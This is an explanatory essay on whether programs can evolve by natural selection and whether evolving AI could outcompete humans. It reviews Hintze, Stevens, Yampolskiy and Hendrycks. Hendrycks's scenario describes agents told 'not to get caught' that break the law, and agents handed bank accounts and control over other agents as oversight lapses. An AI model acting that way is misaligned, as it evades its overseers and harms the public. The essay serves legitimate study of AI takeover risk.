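# Whether Software Can Evolve and Whether Evolving AI Could Displace Humans

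## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Natural selection changes a population when some variants leave more copies than others and so become more common. Darwin proposed it to explain living things, but the idea does not depend on cells or DNA. Since the 1990s, researchers have run small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and evolve. People disagree about whether AI systems could evolve too, and about what would happen to humans if they did. One side, from Samuel Butler in the 1860s to Hendrycks (2023) in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects programs that copy and modify themselves to undergo natural selection, and the winners to outcompete humans. The other side replies that code cannot evolve, because a random change to a working program almost always breaks it. The online magazine Mind Matters (2021) illustrated this by mutating single characters in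 a short BASIC program. One mutation turned the keyword THEN into "THE\", which BASIC does not recognise. Yampolskiy (2018) makes a more academic version of the argument in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a review that found no case of anyone evolving a non-trivial program from scratch.

Some people take neither side. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that machines evolving in the wild could be dangerous, but holds in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that today's AI is as domesticated as a dog. All of them are arguing about displacement, which means humans losing control of their future, or of the resources they live on, to AI systems.

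### The conditions for natural selection

The usual test for whether a population will evolve comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in the population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
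3. Inheritance: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. This makes the conditions easy to meet, but meeting them does not mean that one strain will displace the other. As long as the broth does not run out, the slower strain keeps growing too, even as its share of the population shrinks. For displacement to happen, the winners must also use up or take over things that the losers need.

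Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, tried to fix some problems with Lewontin's wording. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the population gets taller, even if height makes no difference to the next generation's success. So offspring need to inherit the trait, but not the advantage it gave their parents. They only need to be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random.

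Godfrey-Smith also makes two passing remarks that are important for software. First, evolution does not require random variation, meaning changes that arise without regard to whether they will help. It can also occur with directed variation, in which something uses knowledge to guess which changes will help, although natural selection may then explain less of the result. Second, a sharp line between natural and artificial selection serves no theoretical purpose in biology, since a population still evolves when a breeder picks the parents.

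### How a program could meet them

Software easily meets the condition of variation, since two copies of a program can differ in their code, their settings or, for a neural network, their weights (the numbers the network learns in training). Differential reproduction is not much harder to meet, since some programs run faster or attract more users, and people or machines then copy them more often. Hendrycks applies the conditions to AI agents in the same way. Agents may differ in their goals and in how well they plan, developers build new versions on old ones, and the more accurate or efficient agents spread further. On this reading web browsers evolve too, and Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer dying out as Chrome spread. That is a fair use of the conditions, but it shows that a population can meet them without threatening anybody.

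A computer can copy a file perfectly, which gives software inheritance but no variation. If a language model reproduces by copying its own weight file, every copy is identical and selection has nothing to act on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore had small language models reproduce indirectly. Each model writes out a string of text, its genome. When run as a program, the string trains a new model to write out the same string. The model sometimes gets a character wrong, and those errors are the mutations.

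The simplest version had a genome of 1,791 bytes, nearly all of it working code. Over three generations Hintze sampled 60 offspring, of which 43 were exact copies. The other 17 carried mutations, all of them lethal, as critics of software evolution would predict. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that the computer copies but never runs. One mutant had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its children inherited the error. A change like this, which leaves the program reproducing as before (or still passing its tests), is called a neutral mutation. A program's mutational robustness is the share of random changes to it that are neutral. A third version kept its training settings in 48 separate lines that could mutate without causing a crash. At first, about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations in a population of 100, 92% were.

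So a program can meet all three conditions, and whether it does depends heavily on the layout of its code. However, the models were tiny, and copying was the only thing that improved in this experiment.

A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, with help from its surroundings. A program can therefore be a replicator even though it depends on a computer it did not build. Some people object that this dependence means a program cannot really reproduce, but Hintze points out that by that standard viruses do not reproduce either, nor do humans, who need a mate and a supply of amino acids.

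Fitness is the average number of copies a variant leaves that can themselves reproduce. One of Hintze's populations showed why counting copies alone is not enough. The parents of each generation were chosen by how few resources they used to replicate, with no check on whether their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its successor used very few resources, so it took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

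### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose a variant leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals, and starts as one individual in a million. Each generation multiplies the ratio of the variant to its rivals by 1.1. The variant makes up half the population when that ratio has grown from about one in a million to one, a millionfold increase:

1.1ᵗ = 10⁶, so t = ln(10⁶) / ln(1.1) = 13.8 / 0.0953 ≈ 145 generations.

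For most of that time, there is little visible change. At generation 72 the variant's frequency is only about one in a thousand. It reaches 9% around generation 121, half at 145 and 91% at 169. Larger advantages work much faster. In Lewontin's example of an evening primrose, one type of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1, which would cut the losing gene's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed it.

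The calculation leaves out luck. A new variant starts as a single copy, which can easily leave no descendants by chance. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the standard approximation that a mutation with a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of spreading. That is 6% for a 3% advantage and roughly 20% for the 10% advantage in the example, so the same improvement would typically have to arise about five times before it spread.

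Generations also differ in length. A run of 145 generations takes about 3,600 years if each lasts 25 years, but six days if each lasts an hour. Hendrycks relies heavily on this difference, since software might pass through a great many generations within one human lifetime. But the length of a generation depends on what is being copied. Hintze looked at a real pre-trained language model, one of the smallest available, teaching a successor from its own output. A single copy took billions of tokens (the word fragments such models read and write) and days of computing. At three days a copy, 145 generations would take well over a year.

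The calculation starts with a variant that is already 10% better, so it can't be used to estimate how often a change to a program produces one.

### Three kinds of software evolution

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "evolving software" for three different things.

The oldest kind is the evolutionary algorithm, in which an outside program keeps a list of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the best and makes random changes to the copies. Engineers have used the method to improve bus timetables. Hintze uses the timetable to mark the boundary, because selection improves it but it cannot copy itself. Yampolskiy also reviewed this kind of evolution, and the poor record he found is good evidence about random search through code under a fixed scoring rule, but weaker evidence about anything else.

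In other systems, programs copy themselves. The best-known early example is Tierra, built by the ecologist Tom Ray, in which programs reproduced inside a simulated computer. The physicist Chris Adami, who later developed a similar system called Avida, describes Tierra in *Digital Evolution* as a proof of concept that computer programs can evolve. These systems need no scoring rule, because a program that copies itself more successfully becomes more common. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* draws the same contrast between evolutionary algorithms and what biologists call digital organisms, which must survive in a computational world alongside other programs. The mutations in such systems are still random.

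A self-modifying system can change its own code or weights, or those of its successors, on purpose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris accepts the critics' main fact, that the number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits and nearly all of those programs crash or loop forever. Picking one at random would almost never produce a working program, but a designer chooses deliberately. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison with human programmers, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

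Real systems mix these features. When engineers use a language model to suggest the changes in an evolutionary algorithm, the variation is directed, but the outside program still does the copying and the language model does not reproduce. In Harris's model, the AI systems design their successors while humans decide which ones get computing power.

Keeping the three apart also answers the common objection that evolution is a slow and clumsy algorithm no sensible engineer would choose. That may well be true of evolutionary algorithms. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow right* replies that nobody chose to run evolution in the world at large, so nobody can swap it for a better process.

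It matters here who does the selecting, although biologists can ignore the difference. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. Breeding, or domestication, is human-controlled selection, in which people decide which variants get copied. In ecosystem scenarios, selection is uncontrolled and variants spread by their own success. Boudry calls AI systems "feral" if they have moved from human-controlled to uncontrolled selection.

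### The displacement argument in five steps

Hendrycks rests the case on two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. ("Selfish" here means spreading at the expense of others, with or without any intention to.) Each premise contains several claims that could fail separately. Spelled out, the argument needs five:

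1. Programs can tolerate change and profit from it. Many changes must leave a program working, and a few must make it better.
2. Their evolution need not stall. A population that becomes slightly better at copying itself and then stops is no danger to anyone, so the argument needs something close to open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off.
3. Useful variation can arrive fast enough to matter on a human timescale.
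4. AI systems, and not just toy programs, can reproduce with inherited variation.
5. Selection among them would favour traits that displace humans.

The random-mutation objection challenges the claim that programs can tolerate change and benefit from it. If nearly every change is fatal and almost none helps, evolution also stalls because there are too few usable variants, and no amount of computing speed makes up for that. The objection would therefore count against the claims about stalling and speed too. In its strongest form, it also applies to inheritance, because a lineage in which every mutation is fatal has no variation to pass on. This was true of Hintze's simplest genome.

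All of this assumes that the changes are random. If an AI system proposes them instead, and does so well, a program could be extremely fragile under random mutation and still improve quickly. Researchers can measure both how fragile programs are and how good AI systems are at proposing changes.

The objection does not address the claim that selection would favour traits that displace humans. Someone could believe that software evolves readily and still reject that claim because they expect people to keep choosing which systems get copied. This is roughly Boudry's position, though in *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

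## The view that random mutation cannot improve software

Anyone who has written a program knows that one misplaced character can stop it from running. The view that software cannot evolve builds on that experience. Its supporters usually make only part of the argument at a time, but put together it has four premises:

1. Working programs are a tiny fraction of all the strings of characters that someone could type.
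2. Most single random changes to a working program are fatal.
3. Damage compounds, so a program that survives one random change will probably not survive the next few.
4. Nothing guides the search towards a distant new function. Half of a new feature is usually useless, so selection will not preserve it until the other half turns up.

If all four are true, random mutation and selection might tune a program's settings but will never give it an important new ability.

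### How many programs there are

An English keyboard offers 95 printable characters, counting the space. A program of 300 characters, or about ten lines, is therefore one of

95³⁰⁰ = 10^(300 × log₁₀ 95) = 10^(300 × 1.978) ≈ 10⁵⁹³

possible strings. No computer could go through them all. Hans Bremermann's 1962 paper *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* derives a physical limit on computing of about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of machine. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit for ten billion years, would process about 4 × 10⁹² bits. Even if it could test one program with every bit, it would get through fewer than one string in 10⁵⁰⁰.

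Evolution differs from typing at random, which will not find good programs, because it keeps the best variants and builds on them. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* describes an illustration by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which the goal is a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Random typing would take far longer than the age of the universe to produce the line, but Dawkins's program produced it in 43 rounds. The program started with a random string, and in each round it made many copies with occasional errors and kept the one closest to the line.

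An evolving population only has to explore programs close to the ones it already contains. A 300-character program has 300 × 94 = 28,200 neighbours that differ from it by one character, and a computer could test all of them in minutes. Whether mutation can improve a program therefore depends much less on the total number of possible programs than on whether some of its neighbours work, whether any of them work better, and whether the better ones have better neighbours of their own.

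Dawkins's example cannot answer those questions, because its program is given the target and gives credit for every correct letter. The engineer Robert Marks complained to Mind Matters that all the early computer simulations of evolution "were guided to be successful", which is a fair description of Dawkins's program.

### From the Wistar symposium to Stephen Meyer

The argument from computer code goes back at least to April 1966, when mathematicians and biologists met at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia to discuss whether evolutionary theory was sound. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) published the talks and the often bad-tempered discussion in *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*.

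Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, pointed out that a protein made of 250 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, is one of about 10³²⁵ possibilities. He estimated that no more than 10⁵² protein molecules had ever existed on Earth. He concluded that either useful proteins were very common or some regularity led from one useful protein to the next. The geneticist Sewall Wright had already objected that a game of twenty questions can find one answer among a vast number without examining most of them. Likewise, for programs, about 1,970 yes-or-no questions would be enough to single out one string among 10⁵⁹³. Eden replied that there are few short routes through such a space and many long ones, and that life had time only for short ones. Wright's comparison also works only if each step provides some information about where to go next, which selection does only when the intermediate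 forms differ in fitness.

Eden also said that no existing formal language could tolerate random changes to its sentences, and that every attempt to make computers learn by random variation and selection had been "spectacularly unsuccessful", even with billions of variants to try. He allowed that the programmers might have set the problem up badly. He objected only to random changes, and said that programs which use information about their surroundings to modify themselves sometimes work very well.

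Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a mathematician at the University of Paris, made a deeper argument. Mutation swaps or deletes letters in a text without regard to meaning, while selection acts on what the text produces. Evolution therefore needs small changes in the text to often make small changes in the product. Schützenberger knew of no principle that would ensure this, and computer programs did not behave this way. After random changes, he said, the chance of even seeing what a program would compute was less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because "it just jams". A self-correcting mechanism could keep the mutants running, but it would need some built-in representation of what computing means. Even then, nearly every mutant would compute something unrelated to what its parent computed, so selection could not build on earlier improvements.

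This last step is the most interesting because it predicts that evolution would fail even in a language where programs never crash. The figure of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is less impressive. Schützenberger did not derive it in his talk, and it cannot be right for small changes unless none of them work. A 300-character program has 28,200 neighbours that differ from it by one character. If even one of them runs, the chance that a random one-character change produces a working program is at least one in 28,200.

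The biologists mostly answered that organisms are different. Lewontin pointed out that many single amino acid substitutions leave an enzyme working, but with altered properties that may suit a different environment. The embryologist C. H. Waddington, who was chairing, compared the genome to a text whose paragraphs have a logical structure, so that a reader can understand it despite most misprints. Schützenberger replied that this assumed what he wanted explained. Nils Barricelli, who had already used computers to study the evolution of what *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* calls "numerical symbioorganisms", added that not every step has to be meaningful, because parts of a protein may have no role in its function. Only the geneticist Alex Fraser really defended the idea of evolution on computers. His students had simulated simple genetic systems in which useful answers appeared surprisingly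 fast.

The Wistar argument is therefore weaker evidence about software than its later fame suggests. Eden and Schützenberger used the brittleness of programs as a premise in an argument about life, and almost nobody at the meeting had a reason to dispute it. The two men reported the experience of programmers in 1966 and did not measure anything. Schützenberger was not arguing for a creator. When Waddington suggested that he was, Moorhead and Kaplan record the answer "No!" However, MacTutor's *Schützenberger's opposition to Darwinism* describes his lifelong interest in the theory's flaws.

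Others did use the argument against Darwinian evolution. TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF010* quotes a 1970 book by the creationist A. E. Wilder-Smith, who held that computer simulations had refuted Darwin, and replies that later work on genetic algorithms showed the opposite. The best-known recent version comes from Stephen Meyer, who directs the Center for Science and Culture at the Discovery Institute, the main American organisation promoting intelligent design. In *The Origin of Biological Information and the Higher Taxonomic Categories*, Meyer (2004) argued that no current materialistic theory of evolution can account for that information. *Random Mutation, Natural Selection, and Information* (Hall, 2015) excerpts a video in which Meyer says that random changes to a section of code are much more likely to degrade it than to produce a new operating system. In a 2017 podcast, Meyer asked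 whether randomly flipping the zeroes and ones in an operating system is more likely to degrade it or to produce something fundamentally new.

Random changes are obviously more likely to degrade a program than improve it, but a biologist would say the same about a genome. Evolution can work even with a thousand harmful mutations for every useful one, because selection discards the harmful ones. Meyer's question also compares a small change with a huge result. The displacement argument needs small improvements that can add up, not a new operating system from a few flipped bits.

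### Stevens's BASIC program

Richard Stevens, a lawyer with a computer science degree and a fellow of a Discovery Institute centre, tried the experiment. In Mind Matters' *Why Software Cannot Just Evolve*, he describes a system called InforMutation, which makes random changes to a short BASIC program and then runs the result. The program lists the prime numbers up to 101, and works like this:

- Line 100 takes each number T from 2 to 101 in turn.
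- Line 110 works out M, the largest divisor to try: the square root of T plus one, rounded down.
- Line 120 sets the divisor D to 2, and line 130 sends T straight to the printing line if it equals D, which happens only for the number 2.
- Line 140 gives up on T if D divides it exactly. Otherwise line 150 adds one to D, and line 160 goes back to line 140 as long as D is no larger than M.
- Line 190 prints T as a prime, and line 200 moves on to the next number. Lines 490 and 500 end the program.

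Stevens reports two mutations. In one run, InforMutation changed the 5 in line 110 to a W, so that the program had to raise T to the power ".W". It stopped with a syntax error and printed nothing. In the other, the mutation damaged the THEN in line 160. The program printed that 2 is prime, because it doesn't run line 160 for 2, and then crashed on 3. Stevens says that further mutations "nearly always" crash the program too, but gives no counts.

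Two mutations are a very small sample. The program has about 200 characters, so there are roughly 19,000 ways to change one of them. Most are probably fatal, as Stevens says, but it is easy to find some that are not by reading the code. If the 101 in line 100 becomes 102, the output stays the same, because 102 is not prime. If it becomes 901, the program lists 154 primes instead of 26. And if the 1 at the end of line 110 becomes a 0, Stevens's program needs only 246 trial divisions instead of 270, an improvement of about 9%. M is then the square root of T rounded down, which is all the method requires, and the output is identical as long as the computer gets the square roots of 9, 25 and 49 exactly right. This is exactly the kind of single-character change that InforMutation makes.

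This shows that "most mutations are fatal" and "no mutation helps" are separate claims, and Stevens's two runs support only the first. It doesn't show that the program could evolve into something interesting. Stevens suggests the Fibonacci series or the alphabet as possible new outputs, and no single change comes close to producing either.

A bigger problem is that the experiment leaves out reproduction. Stevens stresses that a syntax error is "permanently fatal" because the program will never run again. A dead bacterium never recovers either, but its relatives keep reproducing. A population can survive a very high death rate as long as each parent leaves more than one working copy on average. If a program makes ten copies of itself and eight are fatally damaged, the population still doubles.

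Reproduction with selection also makes it much easier for a line of programs to survive many mutations. Suppose a program has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each random mutation. Its chance of surviving ten in a row without selection is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if a computer tests the mutants after each change and copies only the survivors, it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. Stevens is right that the next mutation will probably break a single program that survived the last one, but this matters much less for a population.

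### The charge against Avida

Stevens was responding to a 2019 announcement that digital organisms in Avida had evolved associative learning. He argues that this could happen only if the designers had either prevented mutations from causing errors or let the organisms keep running despite errors, and he credits the designers with the success in both cases.

He has a point about the engineering. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes how Tom Ray designed the machine code of Tierra, Avida's predecessor, to cope with mutation. Unlike ordinary machine code, a Tierra program often still does more or less the right thing after random bit-flips. Something that evolves in Avida therefore might not be able to evolve in BASIC.

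But Stevens treats tolerating mutations as the same as directing them. A language in which most strings run does not indicate which strings are useful. The mutations in Avida were still random, and the announcement Stevens quotes says most of them were lethal. The designers made evolution possible roughly as chemistry does for life. They also chose which tasks to reward, which is a better reason to call the results guided, but rewarding a task is different from supplying the code that performs it.

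The charge also implies, though Stevens seems not to notice, that software can evolve. If a tolerant language is all that random mutation needs, the remaining question is how tolerant different kinds of software are. Schützenberger would not have agreed that a tolerant language is enough, since he expected mutated programs to compute unrelated things even in a language that kept them running. The evolution of Avida's organisms is evidence against that expectation.

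### Whether anything leads to a new function

Even in a tolerant language, selection can build a complex function only if there are useful steps on the way to it. Mind Matters' *Evolution And Artificial Intelligence Face The Same Basic Problem*, by the engineer Eric Holloway, illustrates this with word ladders, a game in which players change one letter at a time and every step must be a word. CAT becomes DOG in three moves, through COT and COG, but no ladder leads from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. Holloway thinks that evolution faces the same problem, and that AI does too, because a program manipulating ones and zeros has no insight into its environment beyond what its programmers put there.

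This is the strongest part of the case, since long words are isolated from one another and large programs might be too. But the game's rules are stricter than evolution's. A word ladder allows only substitutions, whereas genomes and programs can also gain, lose and duplicate whole sections. Every step in the game must be a valid word, but as Barricelli pointed out at Wistar, parts of a sequence can drift without harm. The game also sets one target in advance, such as PERAMBULATION, while any improvement will do for a population. Whether large programs have enough useful neighbours is a factual question that English spelling does little to answer.

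Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) applies a more mathematical version of this argument to AI. It responds to a *Science* news story about a system that started with 100 random combinations of mathematical operations, then mutated and selected them until it rediscovered several classic machine-learning methods, including neural networks. The programmer Jonathan Bartlett replied that the "No Free Lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready rule out a universally good search method. This is true in the sense that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, including problems with no pattern. But a method can still be good at the problems that actually come up. The theorems also apply to human programmers, who can still improve software.

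### Yampolskiy's review

In 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted an April Fools' joke about Google replacing its programmers with evolving software, and several journalists took it seriously. He could not find a good explanation of why it was a joke, so he wrote one. He counts evolved software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. The software must also evolve from scratch, with no earlier version to build on and no human help. As of 2018, he found nothing that met this standard. The field's celebrated successes were all optimisations of an existing design or set of parameters.

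His most memorable example is AI Programmer, a 2017 system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and just over six million to evolve one that prints "I love all humans". Yampolskiy takes this as evidence that the field progresses mostly by using more computing power, much as random search would. These counts are embarrassingly high, but they don't really support the comparison. Typing those 17 characters at random would take about 4 × 10³³ tries on average. Even allowing for many candidates in each generation, selection needed far fewer tries, presumably because the system could reward partly correct phrases. That advantage disappears when a task has no partial credit. Yampolskiy ends up emphasising this problem, arguing that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, with no smooth slope for selection to climb.

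He considers several explanations for the failure. He thinks it unlikely that thousands of researchers all implemented Darwin's theory incorrectly, and doubts that simulated environments are too simple, given how complex the internet is. He settles on a shortage of computing power, and collects several estimates of how much evolution has used:

- If cells were transcribing all the DNA on Earth at once, they would process about 10³⁹ nucleotides per second. That is about 10²² times the speed of Tianhe-2, a leading supercomputer of the 2010s.
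- Simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, according to the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom.
- The evolution of humans took around 10⁵⁰ operations in total, according to the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. If computers kept getting ten times faster every five years, that much power would be available in about 2080.

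The estimates differ widely because they measure different things, and Yampolskiy adds that evolution may have needed a lot of luck. But they are all estimates of the computation needed to repeat the history of life. They are little help in estimating how much computation it would take to improve a program that already works, a case his "from scratch" condition excludes. The displacement argument starts with capable AI systems that people have already built.

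Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* welcomed the paper and called two of its explanations "more promising": that software is unsuited to evolution, and that Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete. Yampolskiy ranks them differently and does not argue for intelligent design. He notes that if software is unsuited to evolution, that would also cast doubt on the accepted account of the origin of species. He says that rejecting Darwin would be an extraordinary claim that requires ruling out all the paper's other explanations.

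### What programmers object to

Many programmers have practical objections to the idea of evolving software. Regehr, a computer scientist who works on finding compiler bugs, wrote a blog post about a prize-winning 2009 paper on repairing programs by random mutation. The method makes changes near the suspected fault and keeps any version that passes all the tests. The method reminded Regehr of students who tweak their code more or less at random until the tests pass, and end up with convoluted code that fails on every other input.

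Regehr does not think software evolution is impossible. He is happy for engineers to evolve the valve timings of a car engine or the order of a compiler's steps, because someone can check the result without understanding it. He objects to evolving logic that people must understand and maintain. He offered a public apology and several beers if anyone could get five evolved patches accepted into GCC or LLVM, two widely used compilers.

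That is good advice for software engineers, but it has little bearing on displacement. A program that spreads by its own success does not need readable code or maintenance. It only has to keep working in the environment where it spreads. The weakness of tests is more relevant. One of Regehr's readers pointed out that evolution will produce software that passes the tests and does nothing more. But if programs are selected only for survival, passing the test is the same as doing the job.

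The post *Automatic programming, an example*, on the forum LessWrong, proposed evolving a program to find the rule connecting the planets' distances from the Sun with the lengths of their years. A commenter objected that code lacks the redundancy of a genome and breaks if a single character is wrong. Another replied that real code is full of unused variables and functions, and that a syntax error is just a lethal mutation that a computer can detect with little computation. Better still, one could mutate the program's parse tree, which represents its grammatical structure, so that fewer of the mutants would be gibberish.

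People who try randomly mutating code tend to conclude that it cannot improve software. In *Livecoding #38*, Swizec tried to evolve JavaScript one character at a time and got no working code. He blamed the level of abstraction and suggested an algorithm that takes syntax into account. A 2024 doctoral thesis, *Gene Level Geometric Push Program Synthesis*, describes a system whose genetic operators produce source files that compile. So some of the brittleness comes from mutating raw text. Avoiding syntax errors does not make the mutants useful, but it removes the most common example used to argue that they can't be.

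### From inefficient evolution to safe AI

There is good evidence that random mutation is an inefficient way to improve software, but this does not show that software cannot evolve or that AI cannot outcompete us. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, which is sympathetic to the field, says that evolutionary algorithms can rival human designers at tasks such as patching bugs, but that their solutions tend to be limited in complexity.

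Inefficiency makes improvement by random mutation impossible only if useful mutations are too rare for any realistic population to find. How rare is too rare depends on how long each trial takes. If one random change in a million is an improvement, a computer that tests a thousand variants per second will find one about every 17 minutes. If only one change in a trillion helps, it will take 32 years. Evolution would be much slower for large AI models. If each copy takes three days to train, as in the example based on Hintze's estimate, and one change in a million is an improvement, finding one will take about 8,000 years on one machine, or eight years on a thousand. The critics may well be right that large models that reproduce in this way will not get far by random mutation.

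One also has to assume that the changes are random, but they need not be. Eden already knew of programs that modified themselves in better ways than at random, and AI systems can now propose changes to code.

Even if software could not evolve, it would not follow that AI cannot outcompete humans, unless evolution is the only way for AI to become dangerous. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not reproduce or depend on random mutation. People could also build a system capable of displacing humans by ordinary engineering. The intelligent-design version of the argument is especially unreassuring, because if complex functional code can come only from an intelligent designer, AI developers could still write it, and so could a sufficiently intelligent AI system. Concluding that AI is safe requires a separate argument that a system capable of displacing humans is impossible,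 as Holloway tries to show, or that people will keep it under control.

Yampolskiy draws a narrow conclusion about safety. Because complex software seems impossible to evolve, he writes, we are unlikely to evolve sophisticated AI agents that would put us at risk. This leaves open other ways of creating dangerous AI, which he has written about extensively. He thanks Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, all funders of AI safety research, for supporting the paper. In the journal version, he makes an exception for neural networks, calling their evolution a strong possibility for creating human-level AI. He also expects that once such AI exists, it could judge the quality of candidate programs well enough for software to evolve.

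## The view that machines will evolve and outcompete humans

Most people who expect machines to evolve accept that random changes break programs. They think the useful changes will come first from the engineers who build the machines and eventually from the machines themselves.

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the "earliest primordial types of mechanical life". According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler thought machines were "gaining ground on us every day" and would eventually enslave us, and he reused the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. A Victorian steam engine could not copy itself, but manufacturers copied the designs that sold, much as people later spread one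 web browser rather than another. Butler's machines could therefore evolve without random mutation, but only as long as people kept building them.

Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Belin, a lawyer, forecast in *Artificial Life* (1990) that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would probably appear within 50 to 100 years. They conceded the critics' main point, that random variation in the computer viruses of the time was "almost always destructive", so viruses evolved mainly when programmers modified them. But a program's genome is easy to read and edit. They expected people to do the editing at first, for commercial reasons, and more intelligent programs to edit their own genomes later. They called this Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist who thought giraffes lengthened their necks by stretching and passed the longer necks on. In Farmer and Belin's version, the giraffe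 decides that its offspring would benefit from longer necks and does the genetic engineering. They expected evolution through such directed variation to be far faster than Darwinian evolution, as cultural change already is.

They based their timetable on a rough estimate that the brain processes 10¹² bits per second, with 10¹⁰ neurons each switching at 100 bits per second. Extrapolating the growth of computing, they expected machines to match this by about 2025 and artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the century. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only 20 years, because computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every 20 years. They acknowledged that software was harder to predict.

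Farmer and Belin thought economic and political pressure would make artificial organisms at least as sophisticated as humans, and that these organisms might then compete with us. They worried most about self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even if everyone agreed to. Yet they did not want to stop all work on artificial life. They thought our successors might be wiser than we are if humans shaped artificial life well, and that rejecting it without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism". Hendrycks, who makes a similar forecast, finds the idea of AI as humanity's rightful heir deeply alarming. He points out that evolution does not work for the good of the species, so the heirs might live in wasteful arms races with one another.

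### Competition among firms and militaries

Hendrycks starts his argument with a market rather than a machine that reproduces itself. He contrasts two fictional futures. In one, a careful lab discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete. The lab's researchers then shape nearly all advanced AI, and because they are trustworthy, things go well. In the other, many companies use many different AI agents and adapt them to their own purposes.

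Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law. If the likely fines are smaller than the profits from doing so, the rival will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it.

Companies also compete by delegating. Checking an agent's work takes time, so after months without finding a mistake, a company stops checking. It then discovers that a vague instruction, such as asking for a new marketing campaign, works better than a detailed one. To carry out such instructions, the agent needs access to bank accounts, control over other agents and perhaps the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to delegate lose business to those that do, and armies face the same pressure from their rivals. Nobody in this story wants to hand over control, but each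 decision is a reasonable response to what competitors are doing.

The scenario depends on many developers being unable to agree to slow down, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. It also assumes that caution loses developers more money than it earns them, but an agent that breaks the law can be a serious liability to its owner, and customers may not want one. Hendrycks grants that safety has some commercial value but thinks performance has mattered more so far. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect, while AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, taught itself chess and was much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted, and within days of ChatGPT's release users got it to explain how to build a bomb.

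This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better performance. The argument also depends on the claim that the market rewards deception or the pursuit of power, and the history is much weaker evidence for that.

### Variation without random mutation

The random-mutation objection has little force here, because Hendrycks's argument does not depend on random changes to code. AI systems vary because companies design them differently, users customise them, and training gives them different abilities and habits. Developers usually discard changes that break an agent before release. The variation is therefore among whole working products, and we can learn little about it from Stevens's experiment with a BASIC program.

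Inheritance is just as loose. A new AI system can inherit traits from an old one if developers copy its weights, train on its output or merely reuse its architecture and training data. Hendrycks says that strict reproduction is unnecessary, and cites the Price equation, a general description of how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

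Here z is the trait, w is fitness and a bar means an average. The first term is the change due to variants with more of the trait leaving more or fewer successors than others. The second is the change due to successors differing from their parents. The equation does not refer to genes, and it holds whether the differences came from chance or from an engineer.

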